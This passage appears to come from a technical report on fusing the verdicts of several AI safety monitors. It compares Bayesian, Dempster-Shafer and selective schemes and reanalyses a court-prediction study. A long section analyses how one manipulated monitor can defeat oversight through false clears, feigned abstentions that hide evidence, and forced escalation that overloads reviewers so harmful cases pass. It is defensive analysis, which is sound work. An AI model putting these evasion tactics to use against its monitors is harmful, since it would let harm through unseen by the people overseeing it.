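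A different source of evidence may help more than another model. Shu (2026), in *Blind to the Pivotal Vote*, replaced the vote of one judge of computer code with a signal such as the result of running tests. The effective number of votes barely changed, but accuracy rose by 10 to 23 points on decisions with a one-vote margin. Replacing one vote can't change a majority decision with a wider margin, so an average over all cases hides the benefit.

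### When agreement is the reason to act

Selective policies that answer when monitors agree are especially vulnerable to shared mistakes, because cases that every monitor wrongly clears look like the safest ones. In the running example, if the three monitors err independently, they all clear a harmful case 0.10 × 0.20 × 0.10 = 0.2% of the time. If A and C miss the same cases and B misses those too, the rate is 10%. Three clears would then lower the odds of harm by a factor of 5 instead of 253, assuming the clears on safe cases remain independent. Measuring this overlap requires many labelled harmful cases, which are scarce.

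Zhou and Lin (2026), in *JuryProbe*, tested whether three small models missed the same false claims when judging without reference material. They made the false claims by altering a number or a name in true ones. The correlation between two models' misses averaged 0.402 for altered numbers and 0.368 for altered names. Of the claims with altered numbers, 15.9% were accepted by all three models, about 3 times the rate expected if their mistakes were independent. For altered names, the figure was 3.1%, about 18 times the expected rate. Those rates cover only claims that a stronger model recognised as false, so the errors were detectable.

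Zhou and Lin then compared ways of deciding which claims the same judges should check again with a trusted reference. The table gives the results for altered numbers, averaged over ten splits of the data. Each split had 300 test claims, half of them false.

| Policy | False claims accepted | True claims accepted | Extra judge calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote, no references | 42.7% | 58.1% | 0 |
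| Recheck only disagreements | 20.1% | 76.2% | 420 |
| Recheck every claim the majority accepts | 0% | 58.1% | 454 |
| Recheck every claim | 0% | 100% | 900 |

Rechecking disagreements used nearly as many extra calls as rechecking accepted claims, but it let through a fifth of the false claims because all three judges had accepted them, leaving no disagreement to trigger a check. For a safety system, the equivalent of the third policy is to recheck cases that the monitors clear, even when they all agree. That could require many extra calls when almost all cases are safe, so an operator might recheck only a random sample or the cases with the highest stakes.

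The perfect scores also depended on having the right reference. When a simple search tool found the references for scientific claims, rechecking accepted claims reduced false acceptances from 21.1% to about 2%, but it also reduced acceptances of true claims from 59.5% to about 30%. Without references, even a panel of larger judges, with 27 to 72 billion parameters each, unanimously accepted 21 of 190 false scientific claims.

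Cascades have a similar weakness if the stronger judge shares the first judge's mistakes. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, compared the decision model Jev with newer language models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash. On Jev's most confident errors, 96.0% of the language models' verdicts matched Jev's answer, compared with the 50.3% expected if their errors were independent. Letting Jev pass its uncertain cases to one of these models improved accuracy by at most 2.7 points over the best single judge, even with thresholds chosen in hindsight. Some of the shared errors may reflect rating conventions that the human raters followed but the judges were never given.

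Repeated votes from one model can be even less informative. In *The Judge Knows When It Knows*, Dooskin (2026) asked Gemini 3 Flash to predict which of two web pages had done better in a real experiment. A panel of 16 votes was worth about two independent votes. The panel was unanimous on 33 of 109 held-out experiments, but only 75.8% of those unanimous answers were right. Always choosing the new version of the page would have been right on 93.9% of the same 33 experiments. A separate run covered 31 of them and gave the same answer as the panel every time. The sample is small, but it clearly shows that a model's answers can be consistent without being accurate.

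A certificate for the whole policy accounts for shared errors, but only for the kind of overlap found in the calibration set. Zhou and Lin calibrated their panel on claims that contradicted themselves, where shared misses were rare. When they replaced all the false claims with claims containing altered numbers, the panel accepted 42.9% of the replacements. When they replaced only a tenth of the false claims, a new check on 95 true and 95 false claims detected the problem in nine of ten trials for altered numbers but only three of ten for altered names.

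### Whether monitors abstain on the same cases

The product rule can also double count abstentions. In the running example, an abstention from A has a likelihood ratio of 2 and one from C has a ratio of 4, so the product rule gives 8 if both abstain. But suppose one safety filter can block both monitors, and C abstains whenever A does. Both then abstain on 20% of harmful cases and 10% of safe ones, so the correct ratio is 2. The probability of harm is then 2.0%, not the 7.5% that the product rule gives.

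Coverage also falls when monitors abstain on the same cases. Three monitors that each abstain on 20% of cases cover 99.2% of them if they abstain independently, as assumed earlier, but 80% if they always abstain together.

No study appears to have directly measured how often separate monitors abstain on the same cases, but one offers indirect evidence that they sometimes do. Scarinci and colleagues tested judges that could answer "unknown". In 27.5% of the panel's 630 errors, the description contradicted the stated fact but the panel chose "unknown". The panel's answer was the most common of 21 votes, so several configurations must have wrongly abstained on the same product each time.

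The overlap can't be complete for every group of models, because some abstain far more often than others. In *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers*, Wilcox, Gao and colleagues (2026) gave eight models the same 194 science questions, each with a correct answer among the options. Abstention rates ranged from 0.0% for ChatGPT 5.6 Terra to 63.0% for ChatGPT Astra. But a model that abstains often could still abstain on every case where a less cautious model does, and this pattern reduced the ratio for A and C from 8 to 2.

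## A direct comparison of the schemes on 1,000 court cases

Saka (2026), in *Calibrated Trust, Not Sharper Prediction*, ran Bayesian fusion, Dempster-Shafer combination and selective classification on the same scores for cases at the European Court of Human Rights. Neither fusion rule ranked the cases better than a plain average of the scores, and Dempster-Shafer combination ranked them barely better than chance. Selective classification made few errors on the cases it decided, but it sent most cases to a person. Saka works for JudicialMind, a legal AI company with an interest in the conclusion that software can safely decide some cases alone.

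### The task

The task is to predict whether the Court found at least one violation of the European Convention on Human Rights. Each case consists of about 20 to 25 paragraphs of facts. A model scores each paragraph between 0 and 1 for how strongly it points to a violation, and a fusion rule combines the scores into one probability. Saka used three models: Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and a word-frequency model that learned from 9,000 other cases which words tend to accompany a violation.

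The word-frequency model scored all 1,000 test cases, 89.8% of which involved violations. The two language models scored only 200 of them, chosen so that half involved violations.

An operator of AI monitors has a similar problem: they must combine many partial verdicts into one conclusion, and can pass difficult cases to a person. But several monitors usually examine the same evidence, whereas in this comparison one model examines many separate pieces of evidence. None of the models could abstain, and Saka told the language models not to cluster their scores around 0.5. Nobody was trying to fool the system. The rarer outcome made up 10% of the cases, compared with 1% in the running example.

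### Ranking and calibration

These are the results for the word-frequency scores on all 1,000 cases:

| Fusion rule | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Plain mean | 0.834 | 0.111 |
| Belief propagation | 0.820 | 0.198 |
| Bayesian odds | 0.817 | 0.222 |
| Highest single score | 0.755 | 0.140 |
| Dempster-Shafer | 0.541 | 0.150 |

Belief propagation is a version of the Bayesian rule that shrinks each paragraph's evidence to allow for overlap. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 for a violation, 0 otherwise), so lower is better. The differences in AUROC between the top three rules are within the margin of error, but Dempster-Shafer combination is clearly worse.

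All five Brier scores are poor. Giving every case the same probability, 0.898, would score 0.092. Four of the rules rank the cases usefully, but an operator couldn't treat any of their probabilities as accurate.

On the 200 balanced cases, Saka also asked each language model for a single probability for the whole case. These direct answers had an AUROC of 0.830 for Opus and 0.851 for GPT-5.5. Fusing the paragraph scores gave lower AUROCs of 0.816 and 0.783. With so few cases, each figure has a margin of error of about 0.05, so the differences may be due to chance.

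The loss of calibration is too large for that. Fusion raised the calibration error from 0.158 to 0.457 for Opus and from 0.205 to 0.463 for GPT-5.5. A plain mean of the same paragraph scores had errors of 0.160 and 0.125, so the fusion step caused the increase, not how the models read the paragraphs. For comparison, a system that gave all 200 cases a probability of zero would have a calibration error of 0.5.

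### How nine scores above 0.5 became 0.121

One of Saka's cases shows what went wrong. An elderly man wanted legal recognition as a child's father, and the national courts rejected his claim as too late without considering the reasons for the delay or the child's interests. The Court found a violation. Opus scored the nine paragraphs 0.56, 0.58, 0.70 (twice), 0.81, 0.91, 0.92 and 0.97 (twice), and the whole case 0.70. The Bayesian rule combined the nine paragraph scores into a probability of 0.121.

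The rule starts from the odds at the base rate, B = 0.898 / 0.102 = 8.8, and compares every score with them:

odds of a violation = B × (odds of score 1 / B) × (odds of score 2 / B) × … × (odds of score 9 / B)

A score of 0.70 corresponds to odds of 2.33. Dividing by 8.8 gives a likelihood ratio of 0.27, so the rule treats the paragraph as evidence against a violation. It does the same for every score below 0.898, which includes five of the nine. The product of the nine scores' odds is about 5 million to 1 in favour of a violation. But the rule divides by 8.8 nine times and multiplies by it only once, so it divides the product by 36 million overall, giving odds of 0.137, or a probability of 0.121.

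*Every pooling rule has its world* (Tammet, Järv and Draheim, 2026) derives this division for two sources. It is exact if each report is a calibrated probability, all the reports start from the same base rate, and their evidence is conditionally independent. Each report then already includes the base rate, and the division prevents the rule from counting it more than once.

The word-frequency model roughly meets the condition about the base rate, because it learned from cases in which violations were just as common. Opus's scores probably don't, because Saka asked for a score of how far each paragraph leans towards a violation, and a paragraph that leans neither way would naturally score 0.5. The rule treated 0.898 as neutral instead, so it removed a base rate that the scores had never contained. Saka calls this kind of error prior mismatch.

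However, Saka is wrong about the direction in claiming that the high base rate pulled the probabilities towards a violation, the more common outcome. In the worked case the probability moved away from a violation, and Saka also reports that the undamped rule gave 96% of cases a probability of 0.000. That figure can't describe the word-frequency results in the table, since it would imply a Brier score of at least 0.86. It presumably describes the language models' scores, where it would account for nearly all of the calibration error.

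The next table compares several ways of combining the nine scores. The last three rows are new calculations from the scores that Saka published.

| Method | Probability of a violation |
|---|---|
| Opus's direct answer for the whole case | 0.70 |
| Plain mean | 0.791 |
| Bayesian odds, base rate 0.898 | 0.121 |
| The same, with light damping (belief propagation) | 0.286 |
| The same, with strong damping | 0.688 |
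| Bayesian odds, base rate 0.5 | 0.9999998 |
| Average of the log-odds | 0.847 |
| Dempster's rule, ignorance mass of 0.25 per paragraph | 0.999 |

With an even base rate, B is 1 and the division has no effect. The answer is now on the right side, but it is far too confident for nine paragraphs about one dispute, especially as Opus put the whole case at 0.70. This overconfidence comes from a second error, which is treating the paragraphs as independent. If all nine repeated the same evidence, it would be right to average their log-odds, as Tammet and colleagues show for two sources, and the answer would be 0.847. The correct probability should lie between 0.847 and the rule's answer. A narrower range would require an estimate of how many independent votes the nine paragraphs amount to, which Saka doesn't give.

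Saka's remedy is to damp the evidence by multiplying the logarithm of each paragraph's likelihood ratio by 1/√K, where K is the number of paragraphs. For nine paragraphs the factor is one third, and the probability of a violation rises to 0.688. This is still below the base rate of 0.898, so the paragraphs still count as evidence against a violation, and the answer is correct only because the starting probability was so high. On the balanced sample the starting probability should be 0.5, and the same damped evidence would then give 0.20.

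### Why Dempster-Shafer combination failed

Saka recommends removing Dempster-Shafer combination because its results become too certain on long chains of evidence. This overconfidence could come from Dempster's rule, from the way Saka built the masses, or from treating 20 or more related paragraphs as independent.

Saka gave every paragraph an ignorance mass of 0.25 but doesn't say how the other 0.75 was divided. The simplest choice is to divide it in proportion to the score, as in the last row of the table. The nine paragraphs then produce a probability of 0.999 and an ignorance mass of 0.00002. With over 20 paragraphs, the method would produce a probability close to 0 or 1 in most cases.

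If Saka divided the masses this way, the word-frequency scores would have the opposite problem to Opus's, because they contain the base rate and nothing removes it. A paragraph with no information about the outcome scores about 0.898, which becomes a mass of 0.67 on "violation" and 0.08 on "no violation". That acts like a likelihood ratio of 2.8 in favour of a violation. After 22 such paragraphs, the combined evidence would favour a violation by more than 8 billion to 1.

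The length of a case then matters more than its content. A paragraph that scores 0.80 is mild evidence against a violation, because its score is below the base rate. Yet 40 such paragraphs would together support a violation about 400 times as strongly as 20 paragraphs that each score 0.95. Ranking cases this way would give an AUROC close to 0.5 unless length happened to predict the outcome.

The gap between 0.817 and 0.541 most likely comes from the masses used in Dempster's rule, together with any rounding of probabilities that were almost 1. The rule itself can't account for the gap, because it would have matched the Bayesian product and also scored 0.817 if the masses had been converted from the likelihood ratios and the base rate entered once. Dependence between the paragraphs doesn't explain the gap either, because both methods combined the same paragraphs.

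Dependence probably hurt both methods. The Bayesian rule had a suitable base rate for the word-frequency scores and ranked the cases about as well as the mean, but its Brier score was twice the mean's. Counting overlapping evidence many times would have this effect, because it makes the probabilities more extreme without changing the order of the cases much.

An experiment by Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez shows how dependence affects the ignorance mass. They kept the same trees of if-then rules and changed only which rules they combined and how:

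| Evidence combined | Average ignorance mass | Cases where the answer included the right class |
|---|---|---|
| All the rules, with Dempster's rule | 0.07% | 80.7% |
| Only the rules at the ends of branches, with Dempster's rule | 22.9% | 92.3% |
| The same rules, with the cautious rule | 37.2% | 96.8% |

Combining all the overlapping rules removed nearly all the ignorance, while the cautious rule kept the most. Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez consider the cautious rule too cautious for general use, and Saka didn't test it. The study also doesn't report separate results for Dempster-Shafer combination on the language models' scores, or measure how strongly the paragraphs' scores were correlated.

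Saka found that when a conformal prediction layer left Dempster-Shafer combination with a single answer, that answer was wrong about three quarters of the time, which Saka describes as below chance. That description may not hold, because Saka doesn't report how many of these answers were "no violation". Only 10.2% of the cases had that outcome, so if nearly all the answers were "no violation", being right a quarter of the time would be more than twice the accuracy expected from guessing.

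### What selective classification added

Saka's final system drops Dempster-Shafer combination and recalibrates the damped score. It then sets separate thresholds for the two outcomes, using a Clopper-Pearson bound to limit the error rate. Saka tested it on the 1,000 cases with 200 random splits, each using half of the cases for calibration. These results come from the word-frequency model because the language models had scored only 200 cases. The last row of the table is a simple comparison that Saka doesn't make.

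| System, with a target accuracy of 95% | Cases decided alone | Accuracy on those cases | Wrong decisions per 1,000 cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned conformal layer | 29.1% | 85.9% | 38 |
| Tuned system | 14.0% | 96.8% | 5 |
| Always answering "violation" | 100% | 89.8% | 102 |

The untuned layer was less accurate on the cases it decided than always answering "violation". The tuned system was more accurate than both. It decided 140 of every 1,000 cases and got about 5 of them wrong, whereas always answering "violation" would get about 14 wrong in a random 140.

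To reach this accuracy, the tuned system sends 860 of every 1,000 cases to a person. It makes 97 fewer errors per 1,000 cases than always answering "violation" would. Even if the reviewers never make a mistake, the system is worthwhile only if preventing one error justifies at least nine reviews. Saka also reports that the system caught 96.3% of the errors it would otherwise have made, but sending a random 86% of cases to reviewers would have caught about 86% of them.

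The error rate exceeded the limit in 1.5% of the splits for violations and in 46% for the rarer cases without one. For AI monitors, the rare outcome is harm, so an operator could end up with a guarantee that is reliable for safe cases but not for harmful ones.

Saka attributes this failure to the small number of cases without a violation. Half of the test set contains only about 51 such cases, fewer than the 59 error-free cases needed to certify an error rate under 5%. However, a small calibration set should widen the bound, so that the system sends more cases to people. It shouldn't make the guarantee fail in nearly half of the splits. Perhaps the software sometimes used a threshold it couldn't certify.

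Saka further argues that fusion makes language models better at choosing which cases to decide. On the 200 balanced cases, with a target of 90%, the results were:

| System | Cases decided alone | Wrong decisions, as a share of all cases | Wrong decisions, as a share of those decided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus, direct answer | 50.6% | 7.3% | about 14% |
| Opus, fused scores | 21.5% | 4.7% | about 22% |
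| GPT-5.5, direct answer | 59.3% | 7.3% | about 12% |
| GPT-5.5, fused scores | 21.6% | 4.3% | about 20% |

The third column supports Saka's claim, but the last column, which can be calculated from the other two, does not. With fusion, the system let fewer errors through because it decided far fewer cases, but a larger share of its decisions were wrong. The selective layer also doesn't need the fusion step, since Saka acknowledges that a plain mean of the paragraph scores would be an equally good input.

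### Comparisons in other fields

A study of robot mapping shows how easily the inputs can determine which fusion rule does better. Berlenko and Krinkin (2026), in *Equivalence and Divergence of Bayesian Log-Odds and Dempster's Combination Rule*, used repeated laser readings to work out which small squares of a floor plan were occupied. In their first experiment with several robots, Dempster's rule produced obstacle boundaries 12% sharper than the Bayesian rule's. When they adjusted the masses so that a single reading led to the same probability under both rules, the boundaries from Dempster's rule were instead 22% less sharp.

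With these matched inputs, the Bayesian rule also classified more squares correctly in two real buildings, by 0.7 percentage points in one and about 2 in the other. The difference hardly mattered in practice, since both kinds of map led to a successful route 99.8% of the time in a simulated route-planning test.

Even the small Bayesian lead depended on how Berlenko and Krinkin matched the two rules' inputs. They used the pignistic transformation, which splits the ignorance mass equally between occupied and empty. A reading that made a square 88% likely to be occupied had a likelihood ratio of 7.4 under the Bayesian rule, but the matching masses acted like a ratio of only 4.2 under Dempster's rule. When they matched the plausibilities instead, which makes the two ratios equal, the rules tied on accuracy and Dempster's rule did slightly better on the other two measures.

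They attribute Bayesian fusion's lead to the way Dempster's rule rescales after a conflict. But rescaling doesn't change the ratio of the plausibilities, so the weaker readings seem a better explanation. As in the court study, the choice of masses mattered more than the combination rule.

Multiplying evidence can beat averaging. In *Comparative Study of Decision-Level Fusion Strategies*, Makrouf, Zegrari and colleagues (2026) trained two neural networks to recognise seven conditions of a machine, each from its own vibration sensor. On clean signals, all six fusion rules were right more than 99.7% of the time. When the added noise was as strong as the signal, Dempster-Shafer combination was right 67.5% of the time, compared with 53.8% for the better network alone. With slightly more noise, it was right 45.5% of the time, while the other five rules, including the average, scored between 39%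 and 41%.

Makrouf and colleagues assigned no mass to ignorance, and the seven conditions were equally common in their data, so Dempster's rule was the same calculation as the Bayesian product with an even base rate. The result therefore counts in favour of both methods, in a setting with only two sources, separate sensors and no uneven base rate to account for. However, when the two networks strongly contradicted each other, the combined answer could be both confident and wrong.

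Most comparisons involving Dempster-Shafer theory don't include the other two schemes. For example, *Robust Dempster-Shafer Evidence Fusion with Chaos-Conflict Measurement and Historical-Experience Weighting* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested a new method against eight other Dempster-Shafer methods on 16 datasets, but not against a Bayesian product or a system that could abstain. The most valuable part of the new method was a set of weights based on how reliable each source had been on similar past cases.

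In the closest parallel to the court study, Wu and colleagues had a language model score the parts of each long social media post. With each of the five models, their rule was more accurate than a plain mean. The rule gives less weight to uncertain sentences, and without that weighting it becomes the Bayesian product with an even base rate. This simpler version kept most of the advantage over the mean with Qwen2.5-7B, but did worse than the mean with DeepSeek-V3.2 in both Chinese and English. Saka's finding that a plain mean is good enough may not hold for other tasks or models, so an operator would have to compare the rules on their own labelled cases.

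## What one manipulated monitor can do under each scheme

A manipulated monitor returns whatever verdict helps an attacker make the combined conclusion wrong. It can send a false verdict, abstain when it has evidence (feigned ignorance), or cause so much disagreement that the system escalates more cases than reviewers can handle (forced escalation). Bayesian fusion with a fixed table of verdict rates limits how far any one monitor can move the result. Dempster-Shafer combination has no such limit unless the operator discounts the monitors. Selective policies vary widely in how much influence they give one monitor.

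### False verdicts

Under Bayesian fusion with fixed tables, an attacker who controls one monitor can only choose which of its three likelihood ratios enters the product. The table shows the probability of harm in the running example when the other two monitors keep their verdicts.

| Monitor the attacker controls | It clears | It abstains | It flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1% | 2.3% | 13.9% |
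| B | 13.9% | 36.1% | 77.2% |
| C | 0.5% | 13.9% | 28.8% |

A false clear from C lowers the probability of harm from 13.9% to 0.5%, so an operator who stops any case with odds of harm above 1 to 10 would let this one through. A manipulated monitor can change the odds by at most its largest ratio divided by its smallest, which is a factor of 119 for A, 85 for C and 21 for B. Manipulation can therefore do the most damage through the monitors that normally contribute most.

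A good calibration record increases this power. The section on counterexamples describes a monitor that cleared none of 50 harmful calibration cases. That monitor can lower the odds of harm by a factor of 44, and the factor would be 427 if it had cleared none of 500. The operator can cap the factor, but a cap also discards some of the evidence from an unmanipulated monitor whose record reflects its accuracy.

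A manipulated monitor can lower the combined odds of harm without limit if the software accepts the monitor's own estimate of the probability of harm. An estimate of zero makes the combined odds zero whatever the other monitors report, the same kind of veto that caused the trouble in Zadeh's example. Raising any estimate below 0.1% to 0.1% restores a limit. With a base rate of 1%, the lowest estimate then reduces the odds by a factor of about 10, slightly more than an ordinary clear from C. However, an honest monitor with conclusive evidence of safety can't reduce the odds any further either.

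Dempster-Shafer combination allows the same veto. When A puts 0.8 on "harmful", B puts 0.6 on "safe" and C abstains, the belief in harm is 0.615. If C instead puts all its mass on "safe", the belief in harm drops to 0. If C is first discounted by 10%, the belief drops only to 0.138. With a discount of d, a monitor can change the odds by at most a factor of 1/d in either direction, because the discounted monitor gives each possibility a plausibility between d and 1.

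Discounting weakens honest monitors too. Two honest flags with masses of 0.8 raise the probability of harm from 1% to 20.2%. A 10% discount on both lowers this to 11.4%, and a 20% discount lowers it to 7.2%, which is too low for our operator to stop the case.

For selective policies, the damage depends on whether one monitor can decide a case alone. The next table shows how many harmful cases out of 100 each policy clears. Chow's rule uses the same costs as before (10 for a miss, 1 for a false alarm and 0.3 for a review).

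| Policy | C honest | C clears every case |
|---|---|---|
| First confident answer, with C consulted first | 16 | 100 |
| Chow's rule with the product rule's probability | 13 | 58 |
| At least two monitors give the same answer | 5 | 28 |
| Unanimity among those that answer | 4 | 12 |

Without C, Chow's rule would clear 18 harmful cases, so a manipulated C is much worse than no C. Unanimity resists manipulation best because C can't clear a case that A or B flags. The 12 cases it clears are those that neither A nor B flags. When the first confident answer decides, the effect of manipulation depends heavily on the order of the monitors. If C comes last, it decides only the 4 in 100 harmful cases on which A and B both abstain.

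### Clearing a case only if no single verdict decides it

An operator who wants to keep the product rule can add a test that clears a case automatically only if the probability of harm stays below 3% no matter which single verdict is ignored. If C sends a false clear in the running example, ignoring it raises the probability from 0.5% to 3.9%, so the case goes to a reviewer. The table shows the effect on 10,000 cases, assuming reviewers are always right.

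| Policy | Harmful cases cleared | Cases reviewed | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chow's rule, C honest | 13 | 279 | 225 |
| Chow's rule with the test, C honest | 4 | 1,158 | 391 |
| Chow's rule, C clears every case | 58 | 92 | 607 |
| Chow's rule with the test, C clears every case | 18 | 676 | 383 |

The test quadruples the number of reviews when every monitor is honest. At these costs, if C is the only monitor in doubt and every miss is equally bad, the test is worth adding only when the chance that an attacker controls C exceeds about 42%. But an attacker would probably pick the most harmful cases, so the test may well be worth adding even when that chance is much lower.

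### Feigned ignorance

If A abstains instead of flagging, its likelihood ratio falls from 14 to 2 and the probability of harm in the running example falls from 13.9% to 2.3%. A false clear would do more damage, but an abstention is easier to explain as normal behavior because monitors that haven't been manipulated abstain too.

Overall coverage won't reveal the problem, because if A abstained on every harmful case and behaved normally on safe ones, its abstention rate across all cases would rise only from 10.1% to 10.9%. Re-estimating A's abstention rate on newly labelled harmful cases would reveal it and restore most of the lost evidence. A's abstention would then have a likelihood ratio of 1.00 / 0.10 = 10, which brings the probability of harm in the running example back up to 10.3%. An attacker could avoid this by making A abstain on every case, so that its abstentions gave no evidence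 of harm or safety, but the fall in coverage would be obvious.

Dempster-Shafer combination handles this move worse. If A abstains, the belief in harm drops from 0.615 to 0 and the conflict K from 0.48 to 0. The combined masses are the same as if A had never existed, so they don't show that its verdict is missing. Discounting doesn't help because an abstention already has all its mass on the whole frame. To detect the loss, the operator has to log which monitors answered and compare that with how often each normally answers.

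Unanimity also protects less against a manipulated abstention than against a false clear on a single case. In the running example, A's flag and B's clear send the case to a reviewer. If A abstains, B's clear is the only answer and the system accepts it. Over many cases, A's abstentions raise the number of harmful cases cleared from 4 to 12 per 100. Requiring at least two answers reduces that number to 2, but adds about 450 reviews per 10,000 cases when every monitor is honest.

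Poorly written software can record an abstention as a strong "clear" verdict. *No-Harm-Jury A Jury-Based Multi-Dimensional Harm Evaluation Framework for Medical AI Responses* (2026) describes five language models that score medical answers for harm. If the evaluation code still couldn't read a model's output after several retries, it would have recorded a harm score of 0.0 on every dimension. This never happened in the reported runs. The project also has code that excludes unreadable outputs, but those runs didn't use it.

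Unreadable outputs can be common. *RoPoLL* (Acharya, Pan and Verkhovsky, 2026) recorded them as zeros for 13 judges that rated chatbot responses. On average, 0.6% of outputs were unreadable on one dataset and 3.4% on another, where the rate for the smallest judge was 33%. Unreadable outputs from a manipulated judge could be mistaken for ordinary failures like these.

### Forced escalation

An attacker can also attack the reviewers' time. The next table shows how many of 10,000 cases each policy sends to them.

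| Policy | C honest | C flags every case |
|---|---|---|
| First confident answer, with C consulted first | 21 | 0 |
| Chow's rule with the product rule's probability | 279 | 2,331 |
| At least two monitors give the same answer | 892 | 2,584 |
| Unanimity among those that answer | 1,864 | 9,482 |

Unanimity resisted false clears best, but it is now the worst of the four because one dissenting monitor can block any automatic decision. The first policy avoids reviews only by accepting C's flags, which stops all 9,900 safe cases.

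The extra reviews can let harmful cases through. Suppose reviewers can handle 500 cases and the system lets any others proceed. Under Chow's rule with an honest C, they can review all 279 escalated cases, including 49 harmful ones. If C flags everything, the queue grows to 2,331 cases, 54 of them harmful. Reviewers who pick cases at random reach only about 12 of the 54. The other 42 or so proceed, along with 4 that the system clears itself, so about 46 harmful cases get through, compared with 13 when C is honest.

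Reviewing the most probable harms first reduces the 46 to about 21, and it has no drawback when the monitors are honest. C's constant flags multiply the odds of every case by the same factor, so they don't affect the order of the queue. The estimate assumes that reviewers stay alert, which is optimistic because Anthropic's paid testers became much less careful over a session. Blocking unread cases would prevent the misses, but it would also let the attacker stop a lot of legitimate work.

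If one monitor suddenly causes most of the escalations, the operator can suspend it. With monitor C suspended, Chow's rule sends 676 cases to reviewers and clears 18 harmful ones. The software must give the suspended monitor a likelihood ratio of 1. If the software instead records an abstention and applies C's usual ratio of 4, it will send 786 cases to reviewers and raise about 50 false alarms instead of none.

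### How many manipulated monitors a vote can survive

Suppose that f of n monitors are manipulated, u of the honest ones abstain, and all the other honest ones answer correctly. A majority vote among those that answer then has n − f − u right answers against f wrong ones. It reaches the right conclusion only if

n − f − u > f, which means n > 2f + u

The honest monitors that answer must therefore outnumber the manipulated ones, and each honest abstention requires one more monitor. With three monitors, one of them manipulated, the vote can be correct only if both of the others answer. In the running example C abstains, so if the example is harmful and an attacker controls B, A's correct flag and B's false clear produce a tie.

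Such failures would be common. At least one of the honest monitors, A and C, abstains on 52% of harmful cases, and because they also make mistakes, both flag only 35% of them. If both abstain, the manipulated monitor casts the only vote and decides the verdict. A rule requiring the same answer from more than half of all the monitors, including those that abstain, would escalate these cases instead.

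Engineers have studied the same problem in sensor networks, where they call a sensor that sends false reports Byzantine. *Capacity of Cooperative Fusion in the Presence of Byzantine Sensors* describes an early result, from Marano, Matta and Tong, that the error rate can keep falling exponentially as the network grows if and only if fewer than half the sensors are Byzantine. Vempaty, Tong and Varshney later reviewed the field.

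A related question is how many Byzantine sensors it takes to "blind" the fusion centre, so that the reports carry no information. *Asymptotic Analysis of Distributed Bayesian Detection with Byzantine Data* (2014) derives the share as

blinding share = 1 / (chance of changing a 0 to a 1 + chance of changing a 1 to a 0)

If Byzantine sensors always reverse their readings, both chances are 1 and the share is one half, at which point honest and reversed reports cancel out. Sensors that always report 0 change every 1 but no 0, so the formula gives a share of 1, and any remaining honest sensors still provide some information. The same is true of sensors that report at random.

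One monitor in three is below the 50% limit, but the result offers little reassurance for such a small group. It assumes that sensors have the same error rates and make independent errors given the truth, and that the fusion centre uses the best rule for the attack. According to *A Game-Theoretic Approach for Adversarial Information Fusion in Distributed Sensor Networks*, Chair and Varshney's rule requires knowing which sensors are Byzantine and how often they reverse their reports. *Optimum Fusion of Possibly Corrupted Reports for Distributed Detection in Multi-Sensor Networks* (2015) likewise derives different rules for different prior information about where the Byzantine sensors are.

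If an operator knew that C always swapped flags and clears, a clear from C would have a likelihood ratio of 10 in favour of harm, and C would be as useful as before. An attacker therefore has a strong reason to make C swap them less consistently.

Another defence is to remove any monitor whose reports depart from the expected statistics. This works poorly when harm is rare. An honest C flags about 545 of 10,000 cases, and a manipulated C that cleared every harmful case would still flag about 495. The difference is only about two standard deviations, so a test strict enough to catch it would sometimes remove an honest monitor. If the attacker needs only a few harmful cases to pass, the change in the count will be too small to detect.

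### Medians and trimmed averages

Averaging scores gives every judge some influence over the result, however far its score is from the others, while a median limits that influence. *No-Harm-Jury* uses the median of five scores. If two judges are adversarial, this median stays within the range of the three honest scores, which is useful only if the honest judges roughly agree. With honest scores of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.6, two adversarial scores of 0 make the median 0.1, while two of 1 make it 0.6. *No-Harm-Jury* describes the median of all five scores as equal to the median of the three honest ones, which is wrong if both adversarial scores fall on the same side of the honest median.

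A trimmed average removes the most extreme scores before averaging. Acharya and colleagues point out that the operator has to know roughly how many judges are corrupted, because removing too few scores leaves false ones in the average and removing too many discards honest ones. They recommend the geometric median, which is the point with the smallest total distance to all the judges' scores. It doesn't require that estimate, and it can detect odd combinations of scores. For example, suppose three judges give about 2.5 on each of two scales from 0 to 5, and a fourth gives 0 on one and 5 on the other. Both of the fourth judge's scores are valid, but the pair is far from the other judges' pairs.

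In tests on panels of three judges, 30% of the judges' score sets were replaced with random extreme scores. One panel then had an error of 1.18 with the geometric median and about 1.45 with the average. When all the scores were genuine, the geometric median raised the error only slightly, typically by 0.9% and at most by 6.4%.

The largest errors are less relevant to monitors, because software that rejected impossible scores would have prevented most of the damage. The scale ran from 0 to 4, but 40% of the score sets were replaced by values that could lie far outside it. The average then had an error of about 4,951 and the geometric median about 9.2, so neither was usable. When the false scores were all zeros or the reverse of the truth, the two methods' errors differed by no more than about 0.3.

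Even the median fails when most of the panel is corrupted. If each of three judges independently has a 30% chance of returning a false score, at least two will return false scores in 21.6% of cases.

The low cost also applies only when the judges estimate the same quantity. Monitors with independent evidence are different, because their log-odds should add up and a median ignores most of the sum. The next table compares the product rule with two ways of using the median log-odds. One counts the median once, and the other counts it three times to stand in for all three monitors. (With only three monitors, removing the highest and lowest values also leaves the median.)

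| A and B | Fusion rule | C clears | C abstains | C flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both flag | Product rule | 9.1% | 77.2% | 89.5% |
| Both flag | Median, counted once | 5.7% | 5.7% | 9.2% |
| Both flag | Median, counted three times | 68.6% | 68.6% | 91.0% |
| A flags, B clears | Product rule | 0.5% | 13.9% | 28.8% |
| A flags, B clears | Median, counted once | 0.3% | 3.9% | 9.2% |
| A flags, B clears | Median, counted three times | 0.02% | 39.3% | 91.0% |

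Counting the median once gives C almost no influence when A and B agree, but it discards most of the evidence from their two flags. Counting it three times keeps that evidence and still resists a false clear. But when A and B disagree, C determines which value is the median and has far more influence than under the product rule. For a panel of three, keeping the product rule and escalating cases that depend on one verdict would be safer.

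### Learning which monitors to trust

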